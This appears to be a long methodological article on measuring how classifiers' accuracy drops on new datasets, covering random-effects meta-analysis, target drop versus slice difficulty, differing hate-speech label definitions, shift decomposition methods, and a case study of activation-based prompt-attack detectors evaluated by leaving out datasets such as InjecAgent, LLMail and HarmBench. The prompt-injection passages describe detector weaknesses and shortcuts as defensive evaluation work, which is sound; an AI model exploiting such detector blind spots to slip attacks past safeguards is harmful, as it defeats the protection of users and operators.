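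Results are not usually this consistent. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) warn in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that performance tends to vary between hospitals because patients, care and outcomes differ. A test at one hospital therefore gives little information about the others.

Machine-learning researchers occasionally use the same statistics. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026) compares ways of classifying brain signals on 20 datasets, with six paired comparisons on each. It combines the six differences from each dataset into one, so the analysis has 20 observations rather than 120. It then fits a random-effects model with the Hartung-Knapp adjustment to those 20 results, and refits it leaving out one dataset at a time to check that no single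 dataset determines the answer.

### Six gaps from prompt-attack datasets

Fomin published figures that allow the same calculation for prompt attacks. Six of the datasets in the pool have an official test split. For each, the table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on part of the dataset and of one trained without it. The difference between two classifiers is not quite the usual gap, but the same statistics apply. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the accuracies and the numbers of texts.

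| Dataset | Official test texts | Accuracy, dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset held out (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 | 0.4 |
| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 | 0.5 |
| qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 | 0.7 |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| safeguard | 2,060 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
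| deepset | 116 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The unweighted mean of the six gaps is 14.0 points and their standard deviation is 9.9, which gives a standard error of 9.9/√6, or 4.0. The Hartung-Knapp interval for the mean runs from 3.6 to 24.3 points. Most of the spread comes from real differences between the datasets. The variance of the gaps is 97.2, and sampling noise accounts for only about 3.0 of it. The remaining 94.2 gives a between-dataset standard deviation (τ) of 9.7 points. Unlimited texts from the same six datasets would therefore reduce the standard error only from 4.02 to 3.96, while six more datasets with a similar spread would reduce it to about 2.8.

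The prediction interval for a new dataset runs from about −13 to 41 points with K − 1 degrees of freedom, and from −15 to 43 with the K − 2 that Higgins and colleagues proposed. The average gap is probably above zero, but the next dataset could show no gap or one of about 40 points. The same pattern is common in medicine. In a review of 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect, 72% had a prediction interval that included a null effect.

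Weighting the six gaps by the official test sizes gives a mean of 19.8 points, because Mosscap supplies 57% of those texts. Weighting by the sizes of Fomin's held-out tests, which are capped at 10,000 texts for most datasets, gives 16.5. Neither figure is more correct than 14.0. The choice of weights matters less for Fomin's average held-out accuracy over all 17 datasets, which is 81.8% weighted by size and 80.6% unweighted.

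Ignoring the differences between datasets would make the interval far too narrow. If all six datasets had the same true gap, the best estimate would be 14.5 points, with an interval of 14.1 to 14.9 that contains none of the six measured gaps. Fomin's pooled AUROC of 0.912 has a narrow interval, 0.911 to 0.915, for a similar reason: the calculation counts 105,034 texts. That interval applies to further texts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, and would be badly misleading as the likely range for an eighteenth dataset.

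Of the two smallest gaps, safeguard's is precise and close to zero, while deepset's is based on only 116 official test texts and has an interval of about −6 to 10 points. The other four lie between 16.6 and 25.4 points, so no dataset has a gap near the mean of 14.0. The datasets may form two clusters, but six gaps are too few to tell whether they do or whether the sample is just uneven. Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods*, address possible clustering among cancer studies. They train on one study, test on each of the others, and use the scores to sort the studies into clusters before comparing methods within each cluster.

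The normal distribution also fits badly near the limits of the accuracy scale. A gap of −13 points is impossible on any dataset where the comparison classifier scores above 87%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, found in simulations that true AUROCs are often skewed across studies and that the logit transformation, log(p/(1 − p)), brings them much closer to a normal distribution. Applying this transformation to the six held-out accuracies gives a prediction interval of about 29% to 98% for accuracy on a new dataset, which contains only possible values but is hardly more useful.

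### How reliable the intervals are with few slices

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses in each of many settings and measured the coverage of the 95% intervals. The table gives their results for studies of equal size. "Large" differences mean τ² is ten times the sampling variance, and "moderate" means the two are equal.

| Interval | 3 studies | 5 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
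|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors, large differences | 82.1% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| Hartung-Knapp, large differences | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Prediction, large differences | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Prediction, moderate differences | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |

The Hartung-Knapp interval works well here even with three studies. But when large and small studies were mixed, its coverage fell to 85.3% for three studies and 90.8% for five. This is a minor problem for Fomin's data because, although the standard errors differ by a factor of ten, τ² is so large that the total variances, sᵢ² + τ², range only from about 94 to 111.

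Prediction intervals are less trustworthy than the table suggests. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested all the non-Bayesian methods they could find in 3,024 simulated settings. They calculated what share of all possible true effects each interval contained, rather than checking only whether it contained one new true effect. A 95% prediction interval needs to contain 95% of true effects only on average over repeated analyses, and with few studies the share varies widely from one interval to the next. With five studies and large differences between them, about 60% of the intervals from one method contained more than 99% of true effects. A few contained only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%.

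Mátrai and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if real differances account for less than half of the variation. The Cochrane Handbook, the standard guide to medical reviews, is more permissive and encourages prediction intervals for five or more studies if there is no sign of a particular bias. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, criticise the usual choice of degrees of freedom as rather arbitrary and propose a method that typically reaches 95% coverage with more than three studies. But this coverage is an average, so a single interval may still contain far too many or too few of the true effects.

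A tolerance interval gives a stronger guarantee, because it contains at least 95% of the true values with 95% confidence. For Fomin's six gaps, it is the mean plus or minus 4.41 standard deviations, or about −30 to 57 points. Bayesian methods could help by adding outside evidence about how much gaps usually vary, such as results from earlier benchmarks, but with only six datasets the result would depend heavily on that evidence.

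Mátrai and colleagues' caution seems right for classifiers, since few test suites have 15 comparable slices. With fewer, the most informative report is a table showing each gap with its own interval. Fomin's prediction interval is still worth calculating as a warning against treating 14.0 points as a forecast, but its endpoints are not very reliable.

### Shared training data and other complications

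The Hartung-Knapp interval treats the six gaps as independent, but any two of Fomin's held-out classifiers share 15 of their 16 training datasets. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) explain in *Time for a Change* that overlapping training sets make cross-validation results correlated and that no unbiased estimate of the correlation exists. A common rule of thumb replaces the factor 1/n in the variance of the mean with 1/n + (test size/training size). If we count datasets instead of texts, the factor becomes 1/6 + 1/16, and the interval for Fomin's mean gap widens to about 2 to 26 points. The rule was designed for random splits, so this interval is only a rough indication.

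The two accuracies behind each gap also come from different sets of texts. For Mosscap, the first uses 27,728 official test texts and the second uses 10,114 from the benchmark pool. If one set has easier prompts, that affects the gap, and no standard error accounts for it.

Accuracy measures different things in different rows. Mosscap contains only attacks, so its gap is a fall in the detection rate. Enron contains only benign emails, so its gap is a rise in the false positive rate. A cleaner analysis would model the two rates separately.

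Fomin's six datasets are the ones with official test splits, so they are not a random sample either, and this can make a large difference. Held-out error on the six ranges from 3.3% to 30.9%, so Hwang and colleagues' measure gives 30.9 + 27.6/4, or 37.8%, as a guide to the worst error on any dataset. But the error was 57.2% on HarmBench, which is also in Fomin's pool but has no official split.

### Testing many slices

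A developer who tests each slice separately for a gap risks false alarms. If ten slices have no true gap and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Benavoli and colleagues compared two simple classifiers on 54 datasets and found a significant difference on 19, when chance would produce about three. They point out that each test is valid only in isolation and that combining them requires a single overall test or a correction for multiple comparisons.

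The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It remains valid when the tests are correlated, as they are when all gaps are measured against the same in-distribution test set. On the 54 datasets, the limit for each test becomes 0.09%, and at least 12 of the 19 differences remain significant. The invented developer has six gaps to test, three in the detection rate and three in the false-positive rate, so each gap needs a 99.2% interval instead of a 95% one. The interval for slice B's detection-rate gap widens from 1.2–10.1 points to 0.2–12.2.

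The correction is appropriate when the claim is something like "the detector is worse on at least one of these slices", or when somebody looks through the results and reports the striking ones. A single slice that the developer named in advance doesn't need it. The correction can also do harm in security, where missing a real weakness may be worse than investigating a false one.

Benavoli and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that no two classifiers are exactly equally accurate, so even a trivial difference becomes significant in such tests with enough data. The same is true of gaps, which is a reason to report their sizes and intervals rather than list the slices where they are significant.

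The random-effects model also guards against noisy extremes by moving each slice's estimate a fraction sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + τ²) of the way towards the mean, so imprecise estimates move most. The deepset gap rises from 2.5 to 4.2 points, while the safeguard gap, which is estimated precisely, hardly changes.

### Slices are not a random sample

Researchers publish datasets for their own reasons, often in response to earlier ones, and developers use whatever is available. The resulting slices are not a random sample of all possible datasets, so it is fair to ask what a confidence interval over them could mean.

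Medical studies have the same problem, but Higgins and colleagues argue that the model requires exchangeability, not random sampling of studies. Exchangeability is a judgement the analyst makes before seeing the results: the effects are expected to be similar but not identical, and there is no reason to predict which will be larger. If the analyst knows of a feature that matters, the judgement can apply to the differences that remain after accounting for it. They see relying on exchangeability as an advantage of the Bayesian interpretation, since the classical one requires imagining an infinite population of studies.

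Slices A, B and C fail this test. Most developers would expect a new attack type to cause a larger drop than a new style, so the family behind the interval of −29 to 65 points makes little sense. It would be more defensible to analyse several new sources separately from several new attack types. Selecting slices for their large drops, as the BOSS benchmark did, also breaks the assumption.

The interval therefore applies only to a stated family of slices, which the developer should write down before measuring anything. For Fomin's six, the family might be "public prompt datasets with an official test split". A company's incoming email is outside that family, and no calculation on the six gaps can show whether its gap would be similar. Fomin notes that holding out each dataset in turn understates the gap in real use if the datasets share a methodology, and that the error could go either way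 if they are unrepresentative. No such family covers an attacker who keeps rewriting prompts until one gets through, and the worst gap found so far is only a lower limit for that case.

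## Is the classifier failing on the slice, or is the slice harder?

The hypothetical detector catches 95% of the attacks in its in-distribution test set but only 55% of those in slice C. The detector may not have learned to recognise this type of attack. The attacks could also be hard for any detector, or the people who labelled slice C may have used a broader definition of an attack. New training data would help if the detector hasn't learned this type of attack, but would do little if the attacks are hard for any detector. If the definitions differ, someone has to decide what the detector should flag.

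### The target drop

Calderon and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate the problem. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A's test set and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C, a drop of 15 points each time. But a model trained on B scores only 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. The original model is therefore 5 points worse than the B-trained model on B but 5 points better than the C-trained model on C, so it makes little sense to say that it failed on C.

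Let H be the classifier's score on its home (in-distribution) test set, S its score on the slice, and R the score on the slice of a reference classifier trained on the slice's own kind of text. The gap is H − S and the target drop is R − S. Adding and subtracting R gives

H − S = (R − S) + (H − R)

gap = target drop + difference in difficulty

The difference in difficulty compares two classifiers that were each tested on familiar text, so it doesn't depend on how well either of them generalises. The gap and the target drop can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations:

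| Trained on → tested on | H | S | R | Gap | Target drop | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 |
| C → B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 |

The classifier trained on A scores lower on B than it does on A, and lower than a classifier trained on B. Its lower score on C is due entirely to C being harder. The classifier trained on C needs no repair for use on B. Its failure on A is the easiest to overlook, because it scores higher on A than on C and an ordinary evaluation would not flag a problem. But A is so easy that a classifier trained on it would score higher still.

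A negative target drop means that a classifier trained on other text does better on the slice than one trained on the slice's own kind of text. This is surprising, because training on the same kind of text should help. It can happen by chance, but Calderon and colleagues suggest it can also happen when the slice's text is too hard to learn from. For example, a model trained on elementary mathematics may solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level test, while a model trained only on graduate-level problems may fail to learn even the basics.

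For slice C, the missing number can come from the paired comparison described earlier, in which a second detector caught 78 of the slice's 120 attacks, or 65%. Suppose this detector was trained on the first detector's data plus other attacks of the new type. The target drop is then 10 points, with a paired interval of 2.0 to 17.8 points. The difference in difficulty is 30 points, so most of the gap would remain after retraining. Both detectors also need thresholds with the same false-positive rate, or the second could look better only because it flags more.

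The reference classifier needs enough training data too. With too little, R is low, which makes the slice look hard and the original classifier look good. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by using the same amount of labelled data for every domain within a task.

Fomin's comparisons of classifiers trained with and without a dataset are close to target drops. The difficulty of the held-out datasets therefore can't explain the average difference of 14.0 points, since the classifiers trained with those datasets did well on them.

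### How much of the gap is difficulty?

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks with five or six domains each, such as reviews of books, software and airlines. They tested 21 models across more than 14,000 domain shifts. Some models were fine-tuned on one domain and tested on the others. The rest were general-purpose language models given a few worked examples in the prompt, and for these a shift meant that the examples came from a different domain than the test text. The study dates from 2023 and its strongest model was GPT-4, so the sizes of the drops may not hold for current models.

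Among the large fine-tuned models, the average drop ranged from 0.00 points for writing questions about a passage to 23.90 points for aspect-based sentiment, the task of identifying what a review comments on and whether the comment is favourable. The table gives averages over all the fine-tuned models. Its last column is R², the share of the variation in the gap explained by the difference in difficulty.

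| Task | Average drop | Worst gap | Worst target drop | R² of difficulty and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 13.23 | 17.05 | 0.34 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2.72 | 7.14 | 5.12 | 0.83 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 36.05 | 36.55 | 0.27 |
| Answering questions | 0.60 | 6.76 | 4.52 | 0.75 |
| Writing questions | 0.17 | 4.55 | 1.21 | 0.96 |
| Summarising | 0.93 | 4.81 | 2.49 | 0.95 |
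| Writing titles | 1.24 | 6.94 | 4.88 | 0.92 |

R² was between 0.71 and 0.99 for the prompted models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large gap often reflects a harder domain, and that testing only on difficult datasets makes models look more fragile than they are.

That seems right for most of these tasks, but not for the two sentiment tasks, which also have the largest average drops. On those two, difficulty accounts for about a third of the variation or less. Sentiment is also the task in the table most like the yes-or-no classification of prompts or comments.

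A high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference in difficulty is itself part of the gap. Suppose a classifier has a target drop of 10 points on each of three slices, whose differences in difficulty are 0, 10 and 20 points. The gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points, and difficulty predicts them perfectly, yet the classifier loses 10 points on every slice because it was trained on the wrong text. As Calderon and colleagues point out, a high R² shows that the target drop varies little across slices, but the drop may still be large.

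The table has one column for the average drop because the average gap equals the average target drop when every domain serves equally often as home and as slice. Each move to a harder domain is matched by a move in the opposite direction, so the differences in difficulty cancel. They don't cancel for a developer with one home test set, or for a benchmark such as BOSS, whose designers preferred test sets with large drops. Some of BOSS's 33.5-point average gap for sentiment is probably due to harder test sets.

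### When the slice has too few labels to train on

Training a reference classifier can require many labeled texts. Calderon and colleagues had 10,000 training texts per domain for sentiment and 50,000 for judging whether one sentence implies another. Many slices have only a few hundred texts in total.

With even a few hundred labeled texts from the slice, the developer can estimate the target drop. They can divide the slice into five parts, keeping near-copies together, then add four parts to the original training data, retrain, and test on the fifth, rotating until each part has been the test set once. The retrained classifiers serve only as a reference, and the estimate is their score minus the original classifier's. It is probably too low, because more texts from the slice would usually raise R. Repeating the procedure with half as many slice texts shows whether R is still rising.

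The developer can also use a strong general-purpose language model as the reference by giving it the labelling instructions and having it classify both test sets. Suppose the classifier falls from 95% to 80% while the language model falls from 93% to 85%. The language model's 8-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty, so about 7 points of the classifier's 15-point drop are specific to the classifier.

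This estimate assumes that the two systems find the same texts hard. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which different language models often disagreed markedly about whether the same content was hateful, so using several is safer. The language model's score on the slice is also a poor substitute for R. On aspect-based sentiment, the best fine-tuned model in the 2023 study scored 74.4 on familiar domains and 47.2 on unfamiliar ones, an average drop of 27.2 points. GPT-4 scored 51.0 with examples from the right domain. Treating 51.0 as the best achievable score would have put the drop at 3.8 points.

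Human agreement measures a different limit, the reliability of the labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's, a classifier that is really right on a share a of texts has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the classifier's true accuracy a is 95%, its measured accuracy is 93.2% when 2% of the labels are wrong and 86.0% when 10% are. Worse labels on a slice can therefore produce a gap of 7.2 points even though the classifier is equally good on both sets. To estimate the label error rate e, the developer can have two people label the same texts independently. If each is wrong on 10% of the texts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree more often, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

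Human agreement is less useful when the labels don't come from reading the text. A researcher who generated an essay with a language model knows that it is AI-written, even if no reader could tell. Disagreement among readers is then no evidence of errors in the labels, and a classifier may well do better than the readers.

### When two datasets define the target differently

A slice's annotators may have followed a different definition from the one behind the training labels, as with toxicity and hate in BOSS. The target drop doesn't correct for this, because a reference classifier trained on the slice's labels learns the slice's definition. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by focusing on changes of topic and excluding moves to datasets with different annotation guidelines.

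This problem is harder to avoid in hate speech research. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed experiments that trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Most used macro-averaged F1, the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores. Two kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, lost between 2 and 30 points across four datasets.

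Some of these drops were measured from inflated in-distribution scores. Two supposedly state-of-the-art models lost about 30 points on a new dataset, but the researchers who tested them found flaws in the original evaluations. One model's developers had extracted features from the training and test texts together, and the other's had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data.

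The labelling instructions differed too. Yin and Zubiaga compared those of four widely used datasets, named here after their first authors:

| Dataset | Who can be a target | Slurs and offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem | a minority | using a sexist or racial slur counts as hate |
| Davidson | any group or its members | an offensive word is not enough, and annotators should consider the context |
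| Founta | a person or group, because of attributes such as race, religion or disability | no specific rule |
| Basile | women or immigrants | offensive language alone is excluded |

An attack on disabled people is labeled hate speech in Founta's dataset but is a negative example in Basile's. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that such differing labeling criteria result in "essentially different tasks".

Converting the labels solves only some of these conflicts. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, distinguish cases by whether every category in the test set corresponds to one or more categories in the training set. If so, a conversion table is enough, but a classifier trained only on the old labels can't be scored fairly on categories that have no counterpart. Even a complete table involves judgement. To compare two datasets,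 Jin and colleagues counted posts attacking women or LGBT people as "sexist", which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning.

Written definitions are also an imperfect guide to the labels. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, broke down the definitions of six hate speech datasets into components, such as which groups count as targets and whether these include dominant groups like men or white people. They annotated short, clear test sentences with the same components, so they could set each sentence's correct label according to each dataset's definition and check whether a classifier trained on that dataset followed the definition.

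Many classifiers didn't follow the definition of hate speech in the dataset they were trained on. The DGHS definition excludes attacks on white people, but classifiers trained on DGHS flagged them anyway. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus includes attacks on dominant groups, but classifiers trained on it often missed them. Its annotators were also inconsistent. They labelled one post calling men trash as hateful and two other such posts as not hateful.

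Khurana and colleagues also found that classifiers did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. This is evidence against blaming cross-dataset drops on written definitions alone, but it is limited because they counted only how many of the other dataset's hateful posts a classifier recognised, not how many harmless posts it flagged. A classifier that flags nearly everything would do well on that measure whatever definition it was trained on.

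Girón and colleagues try to separate reading a text from applying a definition. They compared how ten organisations and social media platforms define hate speech, then wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A language model answers each question separately. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, then learns from a dataset's labels which combinations of answers count as hate speech in that dataset. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers usually did better on the dataset they were trained on, but the checklist was more robust on others.

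### Relabelling a sample under one definition

Relabelling a sample directly measures how many points of the gap come from differences in labelling, because it changes only the labels and not the texts or the classifier's decisions. Comparing the labelling instructions can only show that labels in the two datasets might follow different criteria.

The developer draws a few hundred texts at random from the slice and as many from the in-distribution test set, shuffles them together, and gives them to annotators with one written definition. The annotators shouldn't see the old labels or the classifier's decisions. They have to relabel the in-distribution texts too, because new annotators may be stricter or more careful than the original ones, which would otherwise look like a difference between the datasets.

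The following invented results are for 300 texts from each set:

| | Right by the old labels | Right by the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 285 (95%) | 282 (94%) |
| Slice | 225 (75%) | 264 (88%) |
| Gap | 20 points | 6 points |

The labels account for 14 of the 20 points. Counting the changed labels would not have shown this, because a changed label can raise or lower the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the annotators changed 51 of the slice's labels, and the classifier had been wrong on 45 of those texts and right on six under the old labels. The changes would give it a net gain of 39 correct answers. If the 51 changes had split almost evenly, accuracy would have barely moved, although the two definitions would still have differed on 51 texts.

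The result depends on which definition the developer chooses. Relabelling under the training data's definition tests whether the classifier can apply what it learned to new text, while relabelling under the definition the product needs tests whether the classifier is useful. If a platform wants to remove attacks on disabled people, a classifier trained on Basile's labels will miss many of them, and those misses are failures for the platform even though the classifier is following its training.

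### Splitting the drop into changed inputs and changed labels

Relabelling takes human work, so statisticians have looked for ways to separate changes in the texts, P(X), from changes in their labels, P(Y | X), using only the labels that already exist. Cai and colleagues call their method DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". It compares the classifier's error rates at home and on the slice using only the kinds of input that occur in both:

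1. Train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to tell home inputs from slice inputs.
2. Weight each home input by the estimated probability that it came from the slice, and each slice input by the estimated probability that it came from home. (These weights assume equally large sets, and the method adjusts them otherwise.) Inputs typical of only one set get almost no weight.
3. Compute the original classifier's weighted error rate on each set.
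4. Arrange the two ordinary and two weighted error rates in order and subtract each from the next.

The weights make both sets represent a shared distribution with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the home set and the slice. The shared density is zero wherever either p(x) or q(x) is zero.

Suppose half of the home posts are small talk, with an error rate of 2%, and half are insults, with an error rate of 10%. In the slice, half of the posts are insults and half are coded slurs. The error rate on insults is 30% there because the slice's annotators judge them differently, and the error rate on coded slurs is 40%. Only insults occur in both sets, so they make up the whole shared distribution.

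| Inputs | Labels | Error rate | Increase (points) | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | home | 6% | | |
| Shared | home | 10% | 4 | shared inputs are harder than the average home input |
| Shared | slice | 30% | 20 | the same inputs have different labels |
| Slice | slice | 35% | 5 | inputs new to the slice are harder than shared ones |

In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states, so people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed labels for the same inputs, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in inputs. When they added education and retrained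 on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or younger and tested on the general population. The method correctly attributed nearly all of the drop, 17.2 points, to new inputs.

This decomposition measures something different from the target drop. A large increase in error from new inputs could mean that the classifier has never seen such texts or that they are hard for every classifier. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a reference classifier. The decomposition also works only for metrics that average a per-example error, so it doesn't apply directly to F1.

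### Why shared inputs are hard to find in text

Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid without shared inputs. Two collections of prompts have hardly any texts in common, whereas thousands of people in two states can have nearly the same census record.

Even when some texts are similar, the result may depend on very few of them. Fomin's second classifier could identify the source dataset of 96.6% of prompts, and a domain classifier that accurate gives most texts almost no weight. Suppose that, out of 1,000 home texts, 990 have a weight of 0.001 and ten have a weight of 0.5. Those ten supply 83% of the total weight, and the weighted error rate is about as precise as an unweighted one from 14 texts.

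The usual solution is to replace the raw text with a summary, such as the features that a language model computes from it, so that different texts can count as the same kind of input. But the summary leaves out information, and the method attributes the effects of the missing information to changed labels. Cai and colleagues analysed two satellite image classifiers, each with its own features, on the same images and labels. The total drops were similar, at 7.4 and 7.0 points, but changed labels accounted for none of the drop with one classifier's features and 5.3 points with the other's. The second classifier's training had pushed it towards features that look alike in both periods, which had evidently hidden differences that mattered.

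For text, a large "changed labels" component may only mean that the features don't capture differences the annotators could see between texts, so it isn't evidence that two groups of annotators disagree.

Features that a person can name are easier to check. Ten yes-or-no questions like those of Girón and colleagues have only 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so two hate speech datasets would probably share many of them. If posts with the same ten answers are usually hateful in one dataset and harmless in the other, someone can read a few dozen to find out why. The language model may answer some questions wrongly, and ten answers omit a lot, so this method can help choose texts to relabel but can't replace relabelling.

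### Subgroups and individual features

Newer methods try to locate the change more precisely. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that a small average drop can hide a large one in a subgroup. In their method, the user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth investigating. The method uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, so a subgroup found by chance is unlikely to pass. It runs separate tests for changed inputs and changed outcomes, then checks whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the result.

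They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average when it moved to a second hospital, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the patients there. For both inputs and outcomes, the tests flagged the number of emergency department visits. The researchers then found that this variable had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

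A text dataset can have the same kind of fault, for example if one source includes the system prompt in every text and another removes it. Singh and colleagues designed the method mainly for tables, and it is less informative for text. It detected accuracy drops in a collection of online comments, but each comment was represented by 768 unnamed numbers, so somebody would have to define meaningful features before the method could find the variables responsible. Small samples are also a problem, because the method treats a variable as a possible explanation unless a test rules it out, and with little data few variables are ruled out.

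Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the features whose relationship to the label has changed. They keep the original model fixed and use the slice's labels to fit a correction:

prediction on the slice = original model's score + δ₁ · feature₁ + δ₂ · feature₂ + …

For a yes-or-no label, the score and the corrections are typically in log-odds. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the candidates. Fitting a small correction takes fewer labels than training a new classifier. In medical records, for example, the method showed that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation for covid-19 after the Omicron variant appeared.

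The method is for tabular data, but a developer could try it on checklist answers. A negative coefficient for "contains a slur" would suggest that the slice's annotators give slurs less weight than the classifier does. It could also mean that the classifier gives slurs too much weight even on the original data. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues fit one correction shared by both datasets and another for the slice alone, so that errors common to both don't count as changes. Their version assumes that the original model has similar faults on both datasets, which is doubtful when the texts are very different.

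## What does a drop on a new source, topic or style show?

Harder texts and different labelling explain part of many gaps. The rest comes from how the classifier handles unfamiliar text, and a developer who wants to improve this needs to know what is unfamiliar about the text. Testing on a new source rarely shows this, because the new text usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. Some researchers have therefore built test sets that differ in fewer ways.

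### Prompt attacks from 17 sources

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how far random splits overstate a prompt-attack detector's performance on new sources. The pool contains 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets (17 after the merger described earlier), and 47% of the prompts are attacks. The detectors are linear classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the detector uses 4,096 of these numbers, recorded at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number, and the weighted sum determines the score.

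Fomin compared cross-validation, in which five random parts of the pool take turns as the test set, with leave-one-dataset-out.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's own figures, though the rounded AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9.) With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attack-benign pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. This result reflects poorly on the detectors Fomin built, so the author's employment is less of a concern here than in the paper's comparisons with rival filters.

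Part of the gap may come from pooling scores across datasets, which can lower AUROC when the scores are not comparable. Under leave-one-dataset-out, a different classifier scores each dataset, and the best cut-off for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But the ranking was also poor within some datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts.

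The drop on a source also depends heavily on the detector. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The drop also depends on the position at which the program records the activations. Recording them four tokens later cut the detection rate on LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails, from 71% to 29%, but raised it on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

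### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

Classifiers can learn shortcuts from one-sided datasets, because any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. In Fomin's pool, for example, every LLMail prompt begins with "Subject:" and is an attack.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin needed features that a person can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at once. Ideally, each responds to one recognisable thing, such as role play. Fomin trained an attack classifier on these features with all the datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn, and calculated each feature's retention:

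retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets, 1.8 without dataset A and 0.2 without dataset B. Its retention is 0.1, because nearly all its weight depended on B. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this criterion for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). For Llama, the share would be 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

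Checking which features respond mainly to attacks would have missed some of these shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so they looked like signs of an attack. One such feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

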